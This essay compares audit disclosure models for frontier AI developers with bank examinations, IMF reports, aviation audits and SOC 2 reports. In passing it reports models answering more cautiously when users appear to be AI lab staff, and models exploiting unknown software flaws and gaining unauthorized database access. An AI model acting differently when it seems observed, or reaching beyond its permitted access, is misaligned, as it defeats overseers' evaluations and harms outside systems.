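# Mandatory audits with optional publication: disclosure models for frontier AI developers

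## Requiring an audit and publishing it are two decisions

Frontier developers are companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several American states now have laws on the catastrophic risks of these models. In California, New York and Illinois, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, as the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Of the three states, only Illinois will require these companies to let an outsider check their safety work.

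A law that requires an audit of a frontier AI developer may not specify who sees the findings. They can go to a government office, stay with the company or appear on a website, and the legislature, the developer or the auditor can make that choice. A disclosure model is the set of rules that determines who receives the audit results, in what detail and when, and who makes those decisions.

Financial regulation has long treated the two decisions separately. An American company that sells shares to the public must have an outside accountant audit its accounts every year, and anyone can read the accountant's opinion in the annual report. American banks must also undergo inspections by government examiners, who give each bank a rating, but banks are not allowed to tell their depositors or shareholders what the rating is.

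California and New York require frontier developers to publish a good deal about how they handle risk, but don't require an outside audit. A company can also commission a voluntary audit and keep the result private. Levi and colleagues suggest something similar, advising developers to consider a trial audit before Illinois's audit requirement begins so they can find and fix problems early.

Separating the two decisions also clarifies which one each objection applies to. In *Required Evaluations* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, weighed public comments on compulsory AI audits. The arguments against them included the lack of agreed standards and the cost, which the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put at hundreds of thousands of dollars. An audit costs nearly as much whether or not the report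 is published, so cost is an objection to requiring audits. Trade secrets bear on both decisions, because the auditor has to see them and a published report could reveal them. The fear that findings would help hackers applies mostly to publication.

### Four kinds of audit

An audit is an assessment by a party that is independent of the developer, has access to non-public information, and states a conclusion. A company's assessment of its own models and an academic's test of a product anyone can buy are often called audits too, but they don't meet this definition. Some of NTIA's commenters wanted the government to require internal impact assessments instead of independent audits.

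Beyond the definition, there is little agreement on what an auditor of frontier AI should do. No standard yet exists for a rigorous audit, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026. The word "audit" covers at least four kinds of work, and secrecy affects each differently. Suppose a developer has published a frontier AI framework, a document stating how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. In it, the developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before employees start using it.

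In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer did what the law or its own framework requires, such as running a test on every model and on time. The answer is close to a yes or a no. The developer's promise is already public, so if the result is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the company kept it. Publishing the result gives away little engineering, because a finding that staff skipped the test for one model doesn't explain how to build anything. The risk is that readers can easily mistake a finding of compliance for a finding of safety, when a company can comply perfectly with an undemanding framework it wrote itself. A committee of the California State Assembly, analysing an earlier version of a bill on AI auditors, separated minimum compliance standards, which cover whether a system meets legal requirements, from advanced safety standards for systems that go substantially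 beyond them.

A review of internal controls examines the sign-offs, access permissions and logs that should stop anyone from using the model before the testers have finished. Even if the developer ran every test this year, the reviewer would report a weakness if that happened only because one conscientious manager kept reminding people. The report is partly a list of weaknesses that someone could exploit. Publishing it is most dangerous when the reviewer has just finished it and much less dangerous once the company has fixed the weaknesses, so the date of publication matters a great deal. If the report were never published, nobody outside could tell that the same weakness had turned up three years running. The Illinois audit will combine this kind of review with a compliance audit.

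A risk assessment estimates how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. It doesn't measure the developer against a promise, and two competent assessors can disagree. If the estimate is secret, the people who would bear the harm don't learn how large the assessor thinks it is, and they lack the information to judge whether the developer's promises were adequate. If the estimate is public, readers may repeat a number without the assumptions behind it. California already keeps some risk assessments from the public, though developers, not auditors, make them. Under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, developers report to the state on catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and those reports are exempt from the state's public records act, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

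Testing a model means running it on tasks to see what it can do, or what a determined user can make it do, which is usually called red-teaming. Publishing the details of these tests can be dangerous. A transcript in which a model walks a tester through a step in making a pathogen would also help a criminal. Published test questions also end up in training data, which spoils the test for the next model. Yet readers learn very little from a verdict alone. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be dealing with, as Krywko describes. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when people presented themselves as AI lab employees. Someone who knows only that a model passed cannot judge whether it would behave the same way with other users. Other researchers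 can run their own tests on a model that is on public sale, but when only the developer's staff can use a model, the auditor's account may be the only outside evidence.

### Five questions that define a disclosure model

Disclosure models differ in who receives the audit result, how much of it they receive and when, who decides, and what happens by default.

An audit's findings can go only to the developer's own managers and board, or also to a supervisor, meaning a public authority with continuing power to examine a company and order changes, or more widely to investors, customers, other governments and the public. An audit can have real consequences even if only the managers and board see it. In September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on AI safety, and on 3 December officials announced dates for carrying it out. The companies will aim to have an independent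 board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concerns publication.

The full report is the auditor's unredacted text. A redacted report leaves out passages on stated grounds, such as trade secrets or security. A public summary is a short account of the audit's scope, conclusions and limits. A disclosure model can combine these, for example by giving a supervisor the full report and everyone else a summary. Even the listed company publishes only part of what its accountant produces, since shareholders read the opinion but never see the working papers.

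An audit result's usefulness can depend on when it arrives. Under a June 2026 executive order, companies may volunteer their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before public release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A finding made during that period can still change the release, while an annual audit may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. But an early finding is also more likely to describe a fault that nobody has repaired yet.

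The power to decide whether an audit is published may lie with the legislature, which sets the rule in advance, or with a supervisor, the developer or the auditor, who decide case by case. This power is often split. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, he offered them the right to publish their findings. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not to redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Someone still has to judge whether a particular redaction was made for a permitted reason or because the finding was unfavourable, and whoever does so holds part of the decision to publish.

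The default, meaning what happens if nobody acts, is easy to overlook. Two contracts might each give the developer a veto over publication. Under one, known as presumed publication, the report appears unless the developer objects. Under the other, it appears only if the developer agrees. The developer has the same power in both cases, but in the first it has to object, perhaps in writing and with reasons, while in the second it can block publication by not replying. The exemption in SB 53 also changes a default. Californians can ordinarily ask to see records held by state agencies, but the exemption removes developers' risk reports from that rule.

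### The interests at stake

The clearest reason to publish audit results is public accountability. People who would suffer in a catastrophe have no contract with the auditor and no seat on the developer's board, so without some published result they cannot judge the company or the officials who supervise it. Publication also puts the auditor's reputation at risk. In Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Bruce Barcott compares AI auditors to the large accounting firms, which stake their reputations on a client's accounts, and recalls that Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's books. That penalty depended on publication, which let investors compare Andersen's favourable opinions with Enron's bankruptcy. Far fewer people could have made the comparison if Andersen had reported in confidence.

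Publicity alone may still achieve little. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, as arguing that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A supervisor's power to order repairs would be one such tool, and it can work without publicity.

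Trade secrets, however, are a reason to limit the audit itself. A thorough auditor of a frontier developer may see how the company trains its models, what data it uses and what it plans to release. One of NTIA's commenters, writing about AI in employment, warned that compulsory audits could violate intellectual property rights. Others suggested "structured transparency", in which auditors may ask only specific questions and do not obtain the underlying data. This protects trade secrets during the audit, but auditors can learn only what those questions cover.

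Information useful to attackers is a separate concern from trade secrets, though companies tend to mention them together, because publishing it can harm people outside the company. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, notes that models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A precise account of which safeguard failed, and how, could help someone repeat the failure on purpose. A developer is free to give up its own advantage by publishing its training methods, but it is not free to accept a risk on behalf of strangers, which is one reason to doubt that its consent should be enough for publication.

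The remaining interest is candour between auditor and company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Employees are likely to say more to an auditor who will not quote them publicly, which is the usual argument for confidentiality. But Chiodo also warned that auditors with a badge and a desk befriend the staff and then find them hard to criticise. Rif Saurous, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Confidentiality may get an auditor better information, but it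 also makes it harder for anyone else to notice when the auditor has been too lenient with the company.

### Five positions

Five positions on disclosure weigh these interests differently.

- Only a supervisor should see the result, because a supervisor can order changes and keep a secret.
- The audited party should decide, and readers can draw their own conclusions about a company that stays silent.
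- Findings should remain confidential unless the developer fails to correct them or to cooperate (conditional publication).
- The law should require a public version, with redactions on limited grounds.
- The auditor should decide, as the party that knows what is in the report and has no model to sell.

### Where frontier AI stands in December 2026

American law so far imposes more duties to publish than to be audited. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois will require one each year from 1 January 2028. Until then, outside evaluation depends on voluntary contracts and promises. Signatories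 of the White House accord, for instance, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. As of late November, Congress had passed none of the bills that would compel independent audits, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California may move sooner. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for mandatory independent testing and verification, and by 2 December lawmakers had drafted bills for the legislature that takes office on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state would see all of the evaluators' findings, unredacted, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

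## The case for reporting only to a supervisor

American bank examination is the most developed system for keeping assessments confidential between a company and its supervisor, and some proposals for frontier AI borrow from it. Anthropic, for instance, has offered to place outside evaluators inside the company and has compared them to bank examiners.

### How a bank examination works

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide state-chartered banks between them. Federal law requires a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for many smaller, healthy banks. At the largest banks, examiners work year-round.

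The examiners ask for loan files, internal policies and the minutes of board meetings. They read a sample of the loans, question staff and check whether the bank's account of its risks is accurate. They then score the bank from 1 (strongest) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, whose initials give the CAMELS rating its name. They also give the bank an overall score on the same scale. Examiners give particular weight to management instead of averaging the six scores, so a profitable bank with careless managers can still do badly.

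The bank's board receives the report. If the examiners have found a serious fault, they list it as a "matter requiring attention", and the board has to commit to fixing it. The examiners later check whether the bank has done so. Nobody outside sees the bank's rating, but a bank with a poor one pays more for deposit insurance and may not get permission to buy another bank. If the bank still doesn't fix the fault, the agency can negotiate a private agreement or issue a formal order, which it normally has to publish.

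The report and the rating are "confidential supervisory information" and belong to the agency, as does the bank's copy. The Federal Reserve's rule, revised in 2020, lets a bank share the information with directors, officers and employees who need it and, on certain conditions, with its outside lawyers and accountants. The bank needs the agency's permission to share it with almost anyone else. The OCC and the FDIC have similar rules, and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. In 2005 the agencies warned banks not to reveal their ratings to insurers, some of which had been asking for them before selling liability cover to bank directors. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts examination reports, so a journalist can't use it to get them from the agency.

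This secrecy covers the examiners' judgement of the bank, but not the basic facts about its finances. Every bank files a public quarterly statement of its loans, deposits and losses, and a bank with public shareholders must tell them about material losses regardless of the examiners' view of those losses.

In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit matters requiring attention, the warnings examiners give banks, to violations of banking law and to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The proposal would not change who may read the warnings, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a later fall in their number reflects better banks or less demanding examiners.

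### Why supervisors want secrecy

Supervisors' main argument for confidentiality is that they depend on frank exchange. In 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington described bank supervision as "an iterative process of comment by the regulators and response by the bank". A loan officer who doubts that a large borrower will repay can tell an examiner while there is still time to act. If the examiner's notes were going to be published, the bank would have its lawyers answer the examiner's questions, and the examiner would probably write a more guarded report.

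They also fear bank runs. A bank puts most of its deposits into long-term loans that it can't recall quickly. If it published a rating of 4, depositors might rush to withdraw their money, forcing the bank to sell its loans at a loss. Even a depositor who thought the bank was sound would have a reason to withdraw, since the other withdrawals could ruin it. Publication could therefore destroy a bank whose problems its supervisor was about to fix. Economists have used published enforcement orders and stress tests to study whether this fear is justified.

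Finally, a supervisor that can order changes doesn't need publicity, and it can act before customers or competitors know that anything is wrong.

The argument about candour applies to AI companies with little adjustment, but the argument about bank runs applies much less well, because a developer's models don't become more dangerous when customers leave after a bad audit. The nearest equivalent is the risk that attackers will exploit a published weakness before the developer fixes it, which is a better reason to delay publication than to rule it out. The government also insures bank deposits, usually up to $250,000, so most customers don't need to know their bank's rating. No comparable scheme covers a catastrophe caused by an AI model.

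### Confidential supervision for AI developers

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a plan for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The plan includes confidential filings on one subject, how far each developer has automated its own AI research. Every quarter, a developer would report measures such as the share of its computing power used for autonomous research and the share of the resulting work that humans check. It would also have to report any material change within four business days.

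ARI adapted this timetable from the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those reports are public, but the government would keep the developers' filings confidential and publish an aggregate report once a year. Developers would publish summaries of only the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. To encourage candour, the government would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, though it would penalise knowingly false statements.

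These filings aren't audits, because the developer writes them. ARI also proposes a standing team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, to test models and inspect safety practices. They would check whether a developer follows its frontier AI framework and whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. ARI leaves open who would see the examiners' findings. The Federal Reserve model suggests the findings would be confidential, but ARI also wants developers to publish their frameworks, test results for released models and regular risk reports. The plan is therefore a clear example of supervisor-only reporting on research automation, but only a possible example for audits.

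The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* sets out a more explicit version for audits. U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, would license private auditors known as independent verification organizations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would check compliance and judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

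The auditor would send its report directly to CAISI and describe any material limits on its access. Within 30 days the developer would have to send CAISI a summary of the findings, an explanation of its response, and the auditor's signed opinion on whether that response was good enough. If the auditor later concluded that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell CAISI. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the auditors' reports. The public couldn't obtain them, because the draft exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act. CAISI would publish only periodic, redacted summaries of the combined findings.

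Banks can't advertise a good supervisory rating, but under this arrangement developers could publicise only their good results. Nothing in the draft's section on audits stops a developer from publishing a favourable report, and another section lets CAISI release a company's information if the company consents.

Second, CAISI would have less power than a bank supervisor. Courts could fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire an auditor, open their records or follow their own frameworks. The audit section lists no penalty for a developer that refuses to strengthen an inadequate framework. CAISI could write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but it would have no express power to halt a model. Another clause bars federal, state and local governments from regulating an activity using information that companies give CAISI about it. That is hard to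 reconcile with CAISI's duty under the same draft to refer problems found in audits for enforcement.

Obernolte and Trahan soon moved away from supervisor-only reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July, would require developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular audit report within 30 days. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A supervisor needs such a power most when the public can't see its findings, yet the sponsors added it in the same bill that gave up most of the secrecy. Trahan outlined a further revision in November but hadn't released its text by the end of the month, Broadband Breakfast reported.

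The European Union already has a system for reporting to a supervisor. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They also send it a report on each such model, normally by the time they release it. The developer writes the report and attaches any available reports from outside evaluators. The Code generally calls for outside evaluation unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

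The public is entitled to much less. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards, and they don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The developer first judges whether publication is necessary, and an outsider who disagrees can't read the full report.

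The AI Office can consult it, however, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to act on what the office finds. The Commission can demand information, require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU's powers, at least, are closer to those of a bank supervisor than the powers in the American draft are.

### RBS: customers without the report

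After the 2008 financial crisis, the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) moved thousands of struggling businesses into a unit called the Global Restructuring Group. The unit was supposed to help viable businesses recover, but many owners accused it of charging them heavy fees and taking their property. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, ordered a "skilled person" review, a report by an outside expert that a firm has to pay for and can't refuse. The consultancy Promontory carried out the review with the accounting firm Mazars.

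Promontory gave the FCA its final report in September 2016. Promontory had found widespread mistreatment of small businesses, though it hadn't found that RBS set out to push healthy companies into distress to transfer them to the unit. The FCA published a short account of the findings that November and a longer summary in October 2017, but withheld the report itself. British law generally makes it an offence for the regulator to disclose a firm's confidential information without consent, and the FCA ordinarily treats skilled person reports as confidential. In February 2018 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published the full text.

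The mistreatment took place between 2008 and 2013, before the review began, so the secrecy didn't cause it. The secrecy didn't prevent compensation either. In November 2016, 15 months before the committee acted, RBS announced that it would refund certain fees and set up a complaints process overseen by a retired judge, at a likely cost of about £400 million. The FCA never disciplined RBS over the unit, because most lending to businesses lay outside its legal powers, which publishing the report could not have changed, and because it concluded that a case against senior managers was unlikely to succeed.

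But for 17 months, customers had to pursue their complaints without the best available evidence of how the unit had worked. English law generally allows six years to sue for breach of contract, so a customer whom RBS had mistreated in 2011 could have lost the right to sue while the report was secret. Outsiders also could not check the FCA's account of what Promontory had found. A barrister compared the longer summary with the full report for the Treasury Committee and judged the summary broadly fair, but only a committee with the power to demand documents could arrange that comparison.

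### Facebook: a supervisor that missed the problem

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users about privacy. Its order required an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, whose assessments went to the FTC. The public could get only heavily redacted copies.

PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" between February 2015 and February 2017. Ten months into that period, *The Guardian* had reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. A researcher had collected the data through a personality quiz that gathered information about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook later estimated that he might have obtained data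 on up to 87 million people. Facebook didn't alert the FTC. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate in 2018 that this was because the company considered the matter closed. The FTC announced an investigation only in March 2018, after a whistleblower had turned the story into an international scandal.

The confidentiality of the assessments can't explain why the FTC missed this, since the story was in a newspaper. The assessments were weak. The lawyer Megan Gray pointed out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that assessors could rely heavily on a company's own statements about its controls. The FTC also had few people to follow up, since only about 40 employees worked full-time on privacy and data security for the whole country.

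Secrecy made it harder for anyone else to compensate for these weaknesses. Gray was working from redacted documents almost six years after the order. If the FTC had published PwC's methods from the start, researchers could have criticised them much earlier, though they might still not have found out what happened to the data.

In response, the FTC strengthened the assessments in 2019 but kept them confidential. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted an order requiring the assessor to gather its own evidence rather than rely primarily on management's word. The company also has to tell the FTC within 30 days if someone compromises the data of 500 or more users. The Great American AI Act draft addresses the same problem with its seven-day rule. An auditor that realised from a report like *The Guardian*'s that its earlier conclusion was wrong couldn't wait for the next scheduled audit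 to correct it.

### What a confidential supervisor needs

Supervisors can reply that publication wouldn't have prevented the original harm in either case. RBS's customers needed a regulator with authority over business lending, and Facebook's users needed a more demanding assessor. Supervisors can also argue that secrecy doesn't have to be permanent. When a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, an inspector general has to investigate the supervisor and report on what it did.

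Silicon Valley Bank is an awkward example for those who favor reporting only to a supervisor. After it failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision and released documents that would normally have stayed confidential. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, and examiners hadn't forced it to fix them in time. If depositors had known this a year earlier, they might just have withdrawn their money sooner, or the bank might have raised more capital while it still could. The public learned how slow the supervisor had been only after the collapse, and a similar review after an AI catastrophe would come too late for the people harmed.

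Someone besides the supervisor therefore needs to be able to notice its mistakes in time. Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, state attorneys general who opted in would read the same audit reports as CAISI and could sue developers themselves. But the draft would weaken another check by protecting licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. If the public can't read an auditor's work and most victims can't sue the auditor, its main reason to be careful is the risk of losing its licence, and that risk depends on how closely CAISI examines its reports. ARI would give verifiers some protection from liability while government examiners were doing the same checks, and reduce it once the government relied on the verifiers.

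The supervisor also needs enough specialists to question the auditor's conclusions. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress had never formally authorised CAISI when the draft appeared. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI pay technical experts as much as the vice president earns, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. CAISI's statutory basis and the audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, which gives specialists little reason to build a career there.

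ARI would begin with government examiners because it sees no healthy market in private verification yet. But it accepts that the government probably couldn't examine every developer continuously as the industry grew. Accredited private firms could then take over much of the compliance work, while the government still decided whether each framework was adequate.

ARI's proposed supervisor would have powers closer to those of a bank regulator. In an emergency, senior officials could stop a model's development or release for 72 hours, and the order would lapse unless they asked a court to extend it. But a supervisor can misuse such powers as well as neglect them. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. If both the criteria and the findings are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government has stopped a dangerous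 model or treated a company unfairly. ARI's proposal would make the safety standards public and let courts review emergency orders, though the filings on research automation would remain confidential.

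## The case for letting the audited party decide

A bank can't publish its supervisory rating, but other regimes make an assessment compulsory and let the assessed party decide whether to publish it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its members' economies and lends to governments in difficulty, has worked this way since 1999 and publishes detailed figures on governments' choices.

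### How the IMF gets consent

Countries that join the IMF agree to regular consultations about their economies, called Article IV consultations after the clause in the IMF's founding treaty that requires them. Usually once a year, a team of IMF economists questions the country's finance ministry and central bank, then writes a report. The report might warn that the currency is overvalued or that the banks are weak. The IMF's Executive Board, whose directors represent all the member countries, discusses the report.

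The treaty generally prevents the IMF from publishing the report without the country's consent. The IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* describes publication as "voluntary but presumed". The IMF treats silence as consent and publishes the report unless the government objects, asks for more time or insists on deletions before the Board finishes considering it. At the time of the review, 27 countries had opted out of this default, so the IMF needed their explicit consent for each report.

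Governments can ask the IMF to delete only certain kinds of sensitive information, mainly unannounced policies and facts that could move markets. Political embarrassment isn't a permitted reason for deletion. Governments can also ask for corrections to factual errors and unclear wording. To prevent negotiation over the text, IMF staff don't show the government a draft before they send the report to the Board. A government can therefore keep a critical report secret, but it can't make the report favourable and then publish it. Letting an AI developer edit its auditor's report would be more dangerous than letting it only withhold the report, because readers might take the edited version for the auditor's real opinion.

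Most governments now consent to publication. In its 2013 review, the IMF reported that nearly half of its members let it publish every document about them, more than twice the share in 2006–08. It published 89% of Article IV reports in 2009–12 and 94% in 2014–22, according to IMF staff figures for the 2024 review. Over the same period, the average delay between the Board's discussion and the publication of a country report fell from 33 days to 16.

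The default is weaker in practice than on paper. IMF staff usually ask for explicit consent even from governments that haven't opted out, and the policy has set no deadline for a reply. About 12% of the country reports published in 2014–22 came out more than 28 days after the Board's discussion. If a report is more than 90 days late, the IMF leaves it out of the "what's new" section of its website. In November 2024 the Board agreed to give governments a deadline and to tell the public what each government had decided. Some directors objected that announcing a government's intentions was inconsistent with voluntary publication.

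### Does publication make the reports less candid?

Publication could make both governments and the IMF less candid. Officials may tell the IMF less if they expect it to become public, and IMF economists may soften their criticism to keep a government's cooperation. The IMF describes itself as both a trusted adviser and an independent watchdog, and it has separate rules for each role. It doesn't disclose what a government tells it in confidence, in some circumstances even to its own Board. It also limits the changes a government can request, to protect its economists' independence.

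The evidence that these rules work is mostly indirect. IMF staff examined requests for deletions and corrections and found no systematic bias in favour of the governments of richer, larger or better-connected regions. But this test covers only changes to finished reports, so it can't detect criticism that an economist decided not to write down. Some civil society groups told the IMF that its reports seemed more candid about some groups of countries than others. This is only their impression, but it concerns the writing stage, which the test doesn't cover.

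Governments also ask for more secrecy when the news is bad. About 21% of published country reports had deletions in the years before the 2013 review, when the financial crisis had left many governments worried about their banks. The share fell to about 12% in 2014–22, mainly because the IMF deleted less about the financial sector. It granted about 64% of deletion requests in that period. If AI developers behave the same way, they will ask for the most redactions after a serious incident, when outsiders most want to know what the auditor found.

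### Airlines and banks: consent as a stage

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, moved from secrecy to disclosure in steps. It audits governments, checking whether each country's aviation authority properly licenses pilots, certifies aircraft and inspects airlines. In the mid-1990s ICAO assessed only governments that asked, and it kept the results confidential. The audits became compulsory in 1999, but other governments received only summaries. From 2005 ICAO let all its member governments read the full reports on a secure website.

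In March 2006, after several fatal crashes the previous year, the heads of aviation authorities from more than 150 countries met in Montreal and agreed that governments should let ICAO publish their audit results by 23 March 2008. After that date, ICAO's website would list the governments that hadn't consented. A government could still refuse, or it could release only a one-page chart of its results instead of the full report. Today anyone can look up the scores of nearly every member country.

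The European Central Bank (ECB) relied on consent for a much shorter time. It supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and each year it tells each one how much capital to hold above the legal minimum for all banks. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The extra amount, called the Pillar 2 requirement, reflects the risks supervisors have found in that bank, so a higher figure usually means they are more worried about it.

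In January 2020 the ECB published each bank's Pillar 2 requirement for the first time. EU law bound it to professional secrecy, so it included only banks that had agreed to publication or had already disclosed the figure themselves, which nearly all had. Publication rested on consent for only about 18 months, because EU law has required large banks to disclose these requirements since June 2021. EU legislators had adopted that rule in 2019, so a bank that refused in January 2020 would only have delayed publication.

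The ECB publishes its list, while American regulators keep a similar judgement secret because they fear bank runs. European depositors can see which banks worry the ECB most, and publishing the list didn't set off a run. But the ECB publishes only the requirement, not the examiners' reasons for it. This is evidence that a supervisor can safely publish a number, but it doesn't show whether publishing a full examination report would be as safe.

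### Reports that only customers see

Customers can also force a company to undergo an assessment. A business that stores other companies' data will often lose contracts unless it can show customers a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm writes this report under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The firm examines the company's security controls and, if the company wishes, its controls on privacy, confidentiality, availability and the accuracy of its processing. In the more demanding Type 2 version, the firm checks how the controls worked over several months.

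A SOC 2 Type 2 report lists a company's controls, how the accountant tested them and what problems the tests found. A customer might learn that the company was slow to cancel the passwords of two former employees. Since an attacker could use such details, companies normally share the report only with customers and serious prospective customers, who must agree to keep it confidential.

A company that wants a report it can show the public can order a SOC 3. The accountant applies the same criteria as in a SOC 2 examination but leaves out the detailed tests and results, so the company can post the report on its website. No general rule requires the company to post it. If the SOC 2 examination went badly, the company can choose not to order a SOC 3, and visitors to its website won't know whether it had a bad result or didn't want to pay for a second report.

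This system is already spreading to AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from the AICPA and AIUC, which certifies AI systems. The service combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from more demand for it.

SOC 2 works reasonably well without publication because the people who need the information can usually get it. A hospital choosing where to store its records can ask for the report and go elsewhere if the findings don't satisfy it. But the people an AI catastrophe would harm may not be customers, and a developer has no commercial reason to send them a report.

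### The strongest arguments for consent

Letting the audited party decide on publication is most valuable when the assessor can't force it to cooperate. The IMF's treaty requires consultations, but the IMF can't fine a government or search its finance ministry. Argentina went without an Article IV consultation from 2006 to 2016, and Venezuela has not completed one since 2004. If every report automatically became public, more governments might avoid consultations, and then not even the Executive Board would learn what was wrong. Missed consultations also make the IMF's publication rate look better than it is, because the rate counts only reports that were written.

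This argument applies well to voluntary AI audits, which a developer can decline, but less well to audits required by law. A legislature can fine a developer that won't admit the auditor, or stop it from selling its models, so the legislature doesn't need to offer a veto over publication in return for access. Lawmakers may still need to offer one to get the law passed if developers are influential enough.

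Letting the developer veto publication also protects it from readers who misunderstand the result. Suppose one developer's auditor reports twelve weaknesses and a competitor's auditor reports two. The first developer may be less safe, or it may have hired a better auditor and given her more access. If both reports had to be published, the first developer would have a reason to hire someone less thorough next time. A veto reduces that incentive because the developer can learn about its weaknesses without making them public.

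But a veto is a crude way to prevent misunderstanding, because it removes the accurate parts of a report along with the misleading ones. The IMF has narrower tools. It publishes the government's views alongside its own, and in 2024 the Board agreed to let governments add to theirs before publication. A developer could similarly publicly explain why its twelve weaknesses were minor or what it had done about them.

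Supporters of consent can also point out that the IMF, ICAO and the ECB all reached near-universal publication after starting with something much more modest. Governments might have rejected compulsory publication if they had had to vote on it at the start. They were more willing to try a voluntary system, and once most were publishing without obvious harm, the rest found secrecy harder to defend.

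### What persuaded them to publish

These high publication rates came from outside pressure as well as consent. ICAO's member governments agreed to a deadline and to being named if they missed it, but foreign governments were also publishing their own safety judgments. The United States had publicly rated other countries' aviation authorities since the 1990s, and airlines from a country that failed couldn't add flights to American cities. The EU published its first list of banned airlines on 22 March 2006, the last day of the Montreal meeting. A government could no longer protect its reputation just by keeping its ICAO audit secret. These pressures came so close together that it is hard to say how much the threat of naming achieved by itself.

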